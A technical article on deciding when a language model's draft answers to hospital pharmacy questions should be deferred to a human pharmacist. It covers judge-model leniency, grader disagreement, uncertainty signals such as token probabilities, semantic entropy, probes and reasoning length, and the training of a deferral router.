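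For deferral, the difference between the two sets matters as much as the leniency. The judge scores the pharmacist's reply and the model's draft on the same scale, and it may be less accurate on the pharmacist's. Students' flawed algebra is very different from a pharmacist's advice, so the gap may not be the same size, but it is still a reason to check the judge on both human and model text. Van Mullem and colleagues validated their judge on 100 answers. It matched the expert's score exactly 55% of the time and was within one point about 92% of the time. Language models had written all 100, so the check doesn't establish how accurately the judge scored the educators' answers.

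In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a university chatbot that answers questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored its replies to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness (whether the university's documents support the reply). The researchers measured agreement by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa between the judge and the human consensus was 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.87 and 0.60, so people also agreed less on correctness, though their agreement fell by a smaller proportion.

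On average, the judge scored correctness 0.202 higher than the people did, which is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then tested a version of the chatbot that gave better answers, and kappa for correctness rose to 0.463. The human raters' correctness scores were clearly higher for the second version, while the judge's rose much less. These figures are rough because there were 43 questions, but they suggest that the judge overrated the worst answers the most, and those are the most important ones for a router to identify.

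Judges can also be too strict. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers about medical images. When it was wrong, it had almost always rejected an answer that the annotator accepted. The pharmacy therefore has to check its judge on its own answers to find out whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

Comparing several judges with each other cannot replace this check, because judges that share a mistake will agree about it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, used judges to decide whether models had answered correctly and whether they had abstained when they should. Three judges agreed with each other 89.4% of the time on answers and 92.3% on abstentions, but the judges' decisions matched human annotations only 84% of the time.

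Hedged answers cause a different grading problem. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave language models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each patient should seek care. Two judges sorted the free-text replies into four levels, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. One model told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to an emergency department if the reading was over 180/120, to see a doctor within a day or so if it was somewhat lower, and to wait a week or two otherwise. Both judges put all four of the model's conditional replies like this under "see a doctor in the next few weeks".

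The researchers then added a fifth label, "deferred", for replies that wait for more information before committing to a level. (The label describes only the reply's wording, and no question goes to an expert.) Both judges moved all four replies to the new label. A clinician who didn't know the judges' labels reviewed 16 replies, chosen to include these four, and agreed well with the judges (kappa 0.808). In two cases, however, only the clinician chose "deferred". In one, the model had recommended monitoring at home, which was the reference answer, but the clinician thought it was too early to commit because the symptoms needed time to develop or subside. In the other, the judges read the reply as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the clinician considered it a failure to commit in a case that called for an urgent recommendation.

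A hedge can be the best possible answer or a dangerous one, and graders may disagree about whether an answer is a hedge at all. The pharmacy's rubric should specify how to grade a draft such as "this depends on the patient's kidney function". The draft should lose marks if the doctor supplied the filtration rate, because it fails to use it, but if the doctor didn't, asking for the rate may deserve full marks.

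### What a lenient judge does to the router

Suppose again that the pharmacist's replies are worth 0.85 and deferring carries a penalty of 0.10, so a deferred question is worth 0.75. A weak draft with a true value of 0.65 should go to her, but if the judge overgrades weak drafts by 0.15, it gets 0.80. The router learns from the judge's grades that such drafts beat deferral, so it keeps them, and each is worth 0.10 less to the pharmacy than deferring would have been. Collecting more grades from the same judge only makes the router more confident in the wrong policy. A calibration test against those grades wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the predictions would match them.

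If the judge also overgraded the pharmacist by 0.15, her replies would get 1.00 and a deferred question would appear to be worth 0.90. The draft at 0.80 would then correctly go to her. An equal bias towards both authors cancels out when the rule compares average grades, but a bias is harmful if it favours one author or affects weak answers more than strong ones.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix the second kind of bias. Suppose the judge correctly grades another draft at 0.78. The pharmacy should send this draft, but the judge ranks it below the weak one, so any threshold high enough to defer the weak draft will also defer the better one.

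The pharmacy can estimate the bias by having experts regrade a random sample of drafts and of pharmacists' replies. Suppose they find that half of the drafts with a judged grade of 0.80 deserve it and the other half deserve 0.65. The average is 0.725, so the router should defer the whole group. Deferring gains 0.10 on each weak draft and loses 0.05 on each good one, for an average gain of 0.025. Deferring only the weak drafts would gain twice as much per question in the group, but would require a better judge or a signal that separates the two halves.

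### When experts disagree

Regrading helps only if the experts' grades are meaningful, and experts disagree for several reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from disagreement that reflects people's real beliefs and experience. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators who had labelled toxic comments reviewed and explained their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the labelling task. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where different answers were equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every task. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. The proportions will differ for drug questions, but a pharmacy could ask its graders to review their disagreements in the same way.

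An answer that was graded carelessly should be graded again. Suppose one pharmacist gives the statin draft 0.5 because she missed its last few words. Her grade contains no information about whether the question should be deferred, and keeping it in the data would train the router to treat dangerous drafts as acceptable.

Graders may disagree because the question is unclear. If the doctor asks whether a drug is safe "in kidney disease", one grader may assume mild disease and another severe disease, and each may grade the draft correctly for the patient she has in mind. The system should then ask the ward how severe the disease is, as it would for any missing fact, instead of deferring. If the graders understand the question but interpret the rubric differently, the pharmacy should rewrite the rubric and not change the router.

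When experts genuinely disagree, there may be no single true grade to predict. The lercanidipine question, on which the official documents conflict, could be such a case. Suppose ten pharmacists split evenly between forbidding the combination with cyclosporine and spacing the doses, and an answer's grade is the share of them who would accept it. A draft that takes either side gets 0.5. If the question goes to an eleventh pharmacist who also takes a side, her reply is worth about 0.5 too, or 0.4 after the deferral cost. Her vote makes the split six to five, but a different pharmacist could easily have taken the other side. A reply that explains both positions might satisfy everyone, whether the model or a pharmacist writes it.

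The hospital may still want a person to decide such cases, because somebody must take responsibility for the choice or because a person can check facts about the patient. This policy is reasonable, but the grades alone don't justify it, so the hospital would have to include responsibility in its costs or make a separate rule.

An average grade of 0.5 can also mean that every expert considers the answer half right. In that case a better reply probably exists, and deferring may well help. The router can distinguish the two situations only if its training data include the spread of the grades. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) proposes an Opposition Index that measures how far raters hold opposed views of an item. In its tests on offensive language, models predicted the variance of the ratings moderately well from the text. Items with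 strongly opposed ratings were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated the opposition.

Graders also tend to disagree more on difficult questions. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) found that graders of answers about health disagreed most on conceptually demanding questions, where many answers were partly correct. Some of these may be good questions to defer, since a specialist has the most to add where partial understanding is common. How long graders take may also indicate their uncertainty. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used response times alongside split votes to measure human uncertainty in educational scoring. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 90% of 2,100 yes-or-no decisions, and their response times helped distinguish easy decisions from hard ones within that 90%. A pharmacist's standards may also shift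 over the months, so it's useful to record who graded each answer and when.

### Sending uncertain grades to people

If experts have time to check only some of the judge's grades, it seems natural to give them the ones the judge is least sure about. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen 2.5 72B on short answers to school science questions. With no grades withheld, the judge matched the human label 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect. With five categories, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant", it matched only 57% of the time, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. It was generally more lenient than the human graders and often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct.

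The researchers then ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept the grade only if enough runs agreed. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% had these effects:

| Grading scheme | Share of grades kept | Accuracy of the grades kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

With two categories, these figures imply that the extra grades withheld were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance, so people would be checking the grades that need it. With five categories, the extra grades withheld were right about 53% of the time, and those kept were right only 64% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, people would have to grade 460, and about 194 of the other 540 grades would still be wrong. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy only on the grades kept. Nobody regraded the withheld ones, so the experiment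 doesn't show how accurate the judge and the people would be together.

Counting the runs that agree is only one way to measure a judge's uncertainty. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures using 14 judge models and 14 sets of graded answers, from chemistry questions to school essays. Each judge graded every answer five times. The best measure on average was entropy, which is 0 when all five grades are identical and increases as they spread over more values. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 have an entropy of 0.67, and grades of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.95, although three of the five runs agree in both cases. However, entropy ignores how far apart the grades are, so grades of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0 also have an entropy of 0.67, even though a pharmacy would be much more worried by a three-point disagreement than by a one-point disagreement.

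No measure was best in every case. The rankings varied more from question to question than from judge to judge. In two case studies, measures based on the grades worked better for the least accurate judge, while measures that compared the judge's written reasons worked better for the most accurate one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the measure to suit the judge and the task, which requires some human grades first.

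A judge's uncertainty is also a poor guide to where people would disagree. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) used variation in the meaning of a judge's explanations to predict disagreement between human graders. The AUC was 0.598, meaning that when an answer the graders disagreed on was paired with one they agreed on, the first had the higher variation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

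Repeated grading also can't detect a consistent bias, which is a more serious problem for the router. If a judge gives the weak statin draft 0.80 ten times out of ten, it will never flag the draft for human grading. This limits even methods that guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people, since the guarantee still depends on a sample of human grades. The pharmacy should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident grades as well as the uncertain ones. It shouldn't just drop the uncertain grades from the training data, because the router would then learn mostly from answers that are easy to grade. Regrading takes time that the same pharmacists could spend on deferred questions. It is most useful for drafts whose grades are close to the value of a deferred question, since an error of 0.15 there changes the decision, while a draft whose true value is 0.30 goes to the pharmacist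 either way.

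## Choosing signals that predict a poor answer

Signals that might separate good drafts from poor ones differ in the computation and access they require. Some use only the text of one answer. Others use token probabilities, several answers to the same question, a second model or the model's internal workings. Researchers often compare signals by AUC, which here is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

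### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

where x is the question and y₁ to y_L are the L tokens of the answer. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so the signal is almost free, but some commercial providers don't release them.

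The product of the token probabilities penalises long answers. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6 give 0.22, while 60 tokens with probabilities of 0.95 give only 0.05, even though each token is more probable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests several signals, including perplexity, which corrects for length because it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means more confidence, and it is 1.67 for the short answer and 1.05 for the long one.

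Averaging token probabilities can hide the model's uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose the model gives 59 of the 60 tokens in a reply a probability of 0.98, but gives only 0.5 to the number in a dose. The geometric mean falls from 0.98 to 0.97, a drop that no threshold is likely to detect. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch the uncertain dose, but it would also flag replies in which only the opening word was uncertain.

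Uncertainty about wording is different from uncertainty about content. The model might give a probability of 0.4 to "Evolocumab is preferable", 0.3 to "A PCSK9 inhibitor such as evolocumab" and 0.3 to "We recommend evolocumab". Each version has a low probability, but all three give the doctor the same advice. The model can also assign a high probability to a single wording that recommends the wrong drug.

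*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in programming, where programs with different text can do the same thing. It compared the uncertainty of seven models with the share of hidden tests that their programs passed. For uncertainty about the text, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, where a positive value means that programs passed more tests when the model was more uncertain. When programs that behaved identically were first grouped together, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.74 for every model. The two kinds of signal differ much less when answers are short. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) found that on factual questions with one right answer, the probability of the answer worked almost as well as a signal based on meaning.

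Token probabilities become misleading when the model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning concludes that a low dose of another statin is safe, the model will give the words of its answer high probabilities because they repeat what it has just written. Welch and colleagues demonstrated this with models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in its wrong answer of 3 inches rose as the reasoning approached that conclusion, and ended up higher than when the model answered without reasoning. In general, reasoning made the answers more accurate but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

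Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar problem in text models by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. He fitted a rule that combined six signals. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the final answer counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it counted as evidence that the answer was wrong in both modes. A pharmacy that switches on its model's reasoning mode therefore can't assume that its old signal still works.

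### Asking the model about its own answer

A second way to use token probabilities is to show the model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The signal, usually known as P(True), compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to other words, the signal is 0.75. This takes one short extra call. It also reduces the problem with wording, since the model assesses one finished answer and the alternatives no longer compete with it for probability. But the model checks the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it. If it has learned that low-dose statins are safe with cyclosporine, it will probably reply "yes" to an answer that says so.

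If a provider returns only text, the pharmacy can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 85%. This signal is much better for some models than for others. Goloburda and colleagues scored signals by their prediction–rejection ratio, where 0 means that a signal ranks answers no better than chance and 1 means that it ranks them perfectly. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B. Even if stated confidence ranks answers well, the percentages may be inaccurate, so the router still has to learn how often answers with a stated confidence of 85% are right.

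### Agreement among repeated answers

Measuring agreement between drafts doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with any model. For example, eight of ten drafts might advise against all statins. Ten drafts cost about ten times as much as one, but they can run at the same time, and a doctor who expects a reply in one to three working days won't notice the delay.

Semantic entropy also accounts for how the remaining answers are spread. A program first groups answers that mean the same, and then computes

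H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of answers in group s and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten drafts recommend the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight advise against all statins and two recommend a low dose of another statin, it is 0.50. If those two drafts disagree with each other as well, it is 0.64. If the program skipped the grouping and treated each different wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.30 in all three cases, because no two drafts use exactly the same words.

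The original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. Wei and colleagues found that counting answers worked equally well in their programming tests. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the correlation with correctness was −0.6738 with counting and −0.6735 with weighting. The pharmacy can therefore use semantic entropy even if its model returns only text, without token probabilities.

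The difficult part is deciding which answers mean the same thing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method in which a program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This suits short answers, but almost every draft of a long reply includes some detail that the others lack. "Use evolocumab and avoid statins" implies "use evolocumab", but not the other way round, so the two go into separate groups. Ten good drafts could end up in ten groups and have the highest possible entropy. A looser test might make the opposite mistake and group "avoid high-dose statins" with "avoid all statins".

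Wei and colleagues tried five ways of grouping programs. Running the programs and comparing their outputs gave the best signal for the four models they compared, and judging from the text whether one program implied another was generally much worse. Written advice can't be run like a program, but a pharmacy can extract the recommended drugs, doses and warnings from each draft and compare those. This signal will miss disagreements about anything the extraction leaves out.

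### Errors the model repeats every time

If all ten drafts wrongly recommend a low dose of another statin, agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is 0, just as if all ten were right. Any signal that measures differences between a model's answers can't detect this error, even with a hundred drafts instead of ten.

Tan and colleagues studied such errors using short-answer questions on science and general knowledge. They sampled 15 answers to each question, in addition to the model's default answer, and classified an error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from errors that varied and from errors that didn't. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, including those for probes, which read a model's internal activations:

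| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on general-knowledge questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained signals at detecting errors that vary across samples, but it does slightly worse than chance when the model repeats the same wrong answer. This is because repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look riskier.

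Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a greater share of larger models' errors.

Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, this chance rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. It also rose in the other nine comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions.

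Agreement still worked well in these tests because reasoning also reduced the number of errors. Its AUC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 without reasoning to 0.92 with it on the mathematics problems, and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets. Welch and colleagues found that agreement stayed reliable, and often improved, when models reasoned about images. Agreement is therefore a better choice than token probabilities for a reasoning model, though the pharmacy will still get some unanimous answers that are wrong.

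### Comparing answers from different models

A mistake that one model always makes may be rare in another. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If the pharmacy's model always recommends a low dose of another statin and a second model never does, comparing their answers will reveal the disagreement.

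Wei and colleagues tested this with programs. They had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each write six programs per problem and looked at the problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved in the same wrong way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the proportion fell to 6%.

They then computed semantic entropy over the combined programs, which equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for how much the models disagree. Suppose one model writes five drafts against statins and another writes five in favour of a low dose. Each model's entropy is 0, but the entropy of all ten drafts is 0.69.

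In another test, the researchers set the threshold to accept only 5% of wrong programs. Semantic entropy computed from Qwen3-8B's programs alone then accepted 40% of correct programs, and using GLM4-9B to write half of the programs raised this to 72%. Both versions used 12 programs per problem, so the improvement didn't require more samples. Gains in correlation were smaller when both models came from the same family, and there was no gain for gpt-oss-120B. Models with similar training may share more mistakes, which would limit how much a second model helps. Each programming problem also had only one correct behaviour, unlike many questions to a pharmacy.

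Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, used agreement between models to decide when to defer on longer text. Several small models each write one answer. A program measures the similarity in meaning between every pair of answers, then averages the similarities for each answer. The answer with the highest average is the candidate to send, and that average is the signal. Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C. The system sends A if the threshold is 0.6, and defers if it is 0.8. The program uses degrees of similarity, so it doesn't have to sort the answers into groups.

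The expert in these experiments was a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares quality when each cascade could use 40% of the computation that the larger model would need to answer everything:

| Task | Agreement between small models | Best token-probability signal | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Summarising news (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
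| Translating French to English (similarity to a reference) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Answering trivia from memory (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement did better than token probabilities on three of the four tasks, but the margins for summaries and translations were tiny. The small models were almost as good as the large one on these two tasks, so even a perfect signal could not have improved the results much. For translation, one of the measures of similarity between drafts was also the measure of quality, which could have favoured agreement. Soiffer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a measure that needs no reference translation, and the cascade scored 0.748 with agreement and 0.747 with token probabilities. When a judge model graded the summaries, both signals scored 3.99, while the large model scored 4.10.

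On a second set of summaries, no signal did significantly better than deferring at random. Soiffer and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading, which compared each summary with a single, very loosely worded reference.

Agreement between models was a poor signal on trivia. The answers were only one to three tokens long and most of the small models did badly, so they disagreed constantly, whether or not the best of them was right. In translation, when Qwen2.5-1.5B supplied all the answers, comparing them with those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a better deferral signal than the larger model's own token probabilities. So the second model can be weaker than the first, as long as it gets enough questions right for its disagreement to help predict a poor answer.

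### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. The simplest kind, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, used for a related purpose, computes

û = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum plus b is 0.85, the signal is 0.70. Once trained, a probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed the activations.

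Training a probe requires a model whose activations are accessible, which rules out most commercial services, and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Probes were the best signals for both kinds of error in the results of Tan and colleagues above. But on the science questions, the probe trained on general-knowledge questions did worse than the one trained on science questions, especially on self-consistent errors. A probe trained on questions about kidney disease may likewise do worse on questions about pregnancy. Like a router, a probe picks up any leniency in the judge model that marked its training answers.

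A second model can help here too. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to another model, trained a separate probe on the second model's activations and combined the two probes' predictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model doesn't have to write its own answer, so there is no need to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

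### The length of the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before its answer, and tends to write more when a question is hard for it. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used trace length as the only signal for deferring to a human expert. To defer 10% of questions, for example, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of trace lengths. This signal requires only counting the tokens in one trace.

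The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025 on 500 questions with numerical answers from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. No people took part. The researchers assumed that an expert would answer every deferred question instantly and correctly, and they measured the error rate on the questions the model kept.

Qwen3 235B initially got 14 of the 500 questions wrong, or 2.8%. Deferring the 7.5% with the longest traces removes about 38 questions and leaves 462, of which Qwen3 got about 1% wrong, or 4 or 5. So the deferred questions included 9 or 10 of the 14 errors, compared with about one if the system had picked 38 questions at random. The expert would also have received 28 or 29 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly. With so few errors, one or two answers noticeably change the percentages, and the paper gives the remaining error rate as "less than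 1%" in one place, 1% in another and 0.5% in a third.

DeepSeek R1 made 29 errors (5.8%) without deferral. Deferring 7.5% of questions raised its accuracy on the rest by about two percentage points, which leaves about 18 errors. Deferring 20% reduced the error rate to 3%, or 12 errors in the remaining 400 questions. OpenAI's o3 made 19 errors (3.8%) without deferral, and deferring the questions with its longest traces didn't improve its accuracy. Its traces averaged 2,200 tokens, compared with about 10,000 for the other two models. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised o3's reasoning in a way that weakened the link between trace length and question difficulty, but they couldn't check this.

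In a second experiment, every question went first to Llama 3.1 405B, a faster model without reasoning. If Llama's P(True) was below the lower of two thresholds, the question went straight to the expert. If it was between the two, the question went to the reasoning model, Qwen3, and if it was above the higher threshold, Llama's own answer was used. Llama alone got 30.6% of the questions wrong, but it took 12 seconds on average, compared with 126 for Qwen3.

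Based on these averages, running Qwen3 on only half of the questions would save about 40% of the time. The actual saving was 28%, because the questions Llama passed to Qwen3 were harder than average and took longer to process. Accuracy on the questions the system did not defer, averaged over deferral rates from 0 to 20%, fell from 99% to 96%. A pharmacy would probably not accept more errors to save about half a minute on a reply that can take days.

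Other tests suggest that length works best on mathematics. Althoubi tested it on eight models and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.97 on problems with open-ended numerical answers, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. He suggests that mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty and that length follows difficulty closely. Length worked just as well for models without reasoning training as for those with it, so the signal isn't specific to reasoning traces. In all eight models, AUCs were 0.08 to 0.22 lower on other sets of questions than on the mathematics problems used for fitting.

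Trace length is a limited signal for individual questions. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on each of four benchmarks and found that the median trace for a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as for a right one, but the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped substantially. In the pharmacy, a long trace might just mean that the patient takes eleven drugs and the model has checked them all.

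Other signals can also seem to work only because they correlate with length. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's output and got an AUC of 0.81 on the mathematics problems, but this fell to 0.47 after he removed the effect of length. A pharmacy considering a more elaborate signal should first check whether it does better than counting tokens.

### Ambiguous questions and questions with several good answers

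Most tests of these signals use clear questions with one right answer. Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. The first had a single right answer, the second accepted any one of several, and the third lacked information that the model needed. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A response to the third version counted as right only if it asked for clarification. The researchers compared 16 signals on five models, using a judge model to mark the answers. These are average scores for four of the signals, on the scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect ordering:

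| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (whole answer) | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All 16 signals got worse in both cases, but for opposite reasons. When several answers are right, the signals overstate the risk. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly between them, each gets 1/N. The model's answers also differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so agreement is low. Suppose ward staff ask for an example of a PCSK9 inhibitor, and half of the drafts name evolocumab and half name alirocumab. The router may then defer a question that the model can answer well.

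When a question is ambiguous, the signals understate the risk. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to choose one interpretation and answer confidently and consistently. Suppose the doctor asks whether a drug is safe "in kidney disease" without giving the filtration rate. If all ten drafts assume mild disease, they agree perfectly, but the answer could be dangerous for this patient. No single threshold fixes both problems, because raising it to catch the ambiguous question sends even more harmless questions to the pharmacist.

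It makes more sense to check for missing information separately, before the model writes a draft. Liu and colleagues trained their probe to do this. They had a language model make clear medical questions vague, then trained the probe to distinguish the two versions using the activations at the end of the question. One vague question was "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which omits the patient's age, illnesses and other drugs. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the system asks the user for details. Across four open models, this improved accuracy by an average of 9.48%. The probe could help decide when to ask the ward for a filtration rate, but it doesn't detect wrong answers, so it wouldn't catch a mistaken claim about statins.

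### Why the expert needs a separate prediction

All of these signals describe only the model or its question, and none of them indicates whether the pharmacist would do better.

Suppose the model has a predicted grade of 0.6 on two questions. One is about adjusting a dose for poor kidney function, where the pharmacist's replies average 0.9. The other is about a rare interaction with little research, where her replies average 0.55. After subtracting a deferral cost of 0.10, deferring scores 0.80 on the first question and 0.45 on the second. The system should defer only the first, but no signal from the model can distinguish the two if the model is equally unsure about both.

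On questions about a passage, Soiffer and colleagues' cascade had an accuracy of 0.843, while the larger model, which served as the expert, had 0.827 on its own. Deferring every question would therefore have lowered accuracy and cost more.

Zellinger and Thomson warn of a related problem that they call accuracy drag. If people and the model find the same questions difficult, the expert will be less accurate on deferred questions than she is on average. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time on the questions deferred to her. Zellinger and Thomson therefore recommend choosing experts by their performance on the questions that the model finds hard. They also speculate that the best mathematicians might do worse than a model on routine problems, out of boredom, but better on problems that need imagination.

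### Which signal to try first

The choice depends mainly on what the provider makes available and how long the answers are. Token probabilities are the obvious place to start if they are available, answers are short and the model doesn't reason first. They need no extra calls and did about as well as semantic entropy on clear factual questions. P(True) takes one more short call and is worth adding. For a reasoning model, the pharmacy should skip the answer's token probabilities and start with agreement.

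If the provider supplies only text and the pharmacy can afford only one draft per question, the pharmacy can ask the model to state its confidence and record the length of the output. It needs to test both signals on its own graded questions, since stated confidence was a poor signal in some models and length was useless for o3. If the pharmacy can afford several drafts, agreement between them is usually the better signal, and semantic entropy requires only a little more calculation on the same drafts.

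If the pharmacy has access to a second model, it should split the drafts between the two, ideally using models from different families. This costs about the same if their prices are similar, and it can catch some of the errors that one model always repeats. If the pharmacy uses open models and has enough reliably graded answers, a probe is the best option on the evidence so far, especially for repeated errors. But the pharmacy should test the probe on types of question that were not in its training data.

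Combining every available signal may not help. Althoubi's combination of six signals did slightly better than agreement alone when his test included the questions used to fit it, but no better on the four other sets. A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another, so the pharmacy should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

For the statin question, a reasonable first system would check that the doctor had supplied the facts the answer depends on, such as the patient's filtration rate and current drugs. It would then ask two commercial models for five drafts each and compare the drugs, doses and warnings in the drafts.

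## Training a router and setting its threshold

Once a pharmacy has chosen its signals, it needs a rule for turning them into a decision. If it has many questions that both the model and a pharmacist have answered, it can train a router on them. If it has only a hundred or so graded drafts, it can calibrate one signal and set a threshold on it.

### Training only the router

The original form of learning to defer trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. A pharmacy that rents a commercial language model can't retrain it, so it needs a two-stage approach, which keeps the model fixed and trains only the router. The drawback is that the model can't specialise in the questions the pharmacist finds hard.

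Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat the fixed model as one more expert on the list of possible answerers. As before, the loss is the cost of whichever one the router picks, but the costs don't have to be errors in labels. For free-form answers, they can be

c_model = 1 − (grade of the model's answer)

c_expert = 1 − (grade of the expert's answer) + (deferral cost).

Suppose the model's draft scores 0.60, the pharmacist's reply to the same question scores 0.85, and the penalty for deferring is 0.10. The loss is 0.40 (1 − 0.60) if the model answers and 0.25 (1 − 0.85 + 0.10) if it defers, so deferring lowers the loss by 0.15.

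This loss is unsuitable for training because it changes in jumps. A small adjustment to the router usually leaves every decision as it was, so the training program can't tell which adjustments help. The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth loss that is easier to minimise. If p is the router's probability of deferring, one of the surrogates that Mao and colleagues analyse is

−c_model · log p − c_expert · log(1 − p).

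Each choice gets the other's cost as its weight. An expensive mistake by the model makes it important to raise p, and an expensive expert makes it important to lower p. The minimum is at

p = c_model / (c_model + c_expert),

which is 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 in the example. The router defers when p is above 0.5, which happens when the model's cost is higher than the expert's.

A new question has no grades yet, so the router relies on the grades from past questions with similar signals. Suppose that at some signal level, half of the model's drafts were perfect, the other half had a loss of 0.80 each, and deferring to the pharmacist always had a loss of 0.25. The model's average loss is 0.40, so the target is again 0.62 and the router defers all of these questions.

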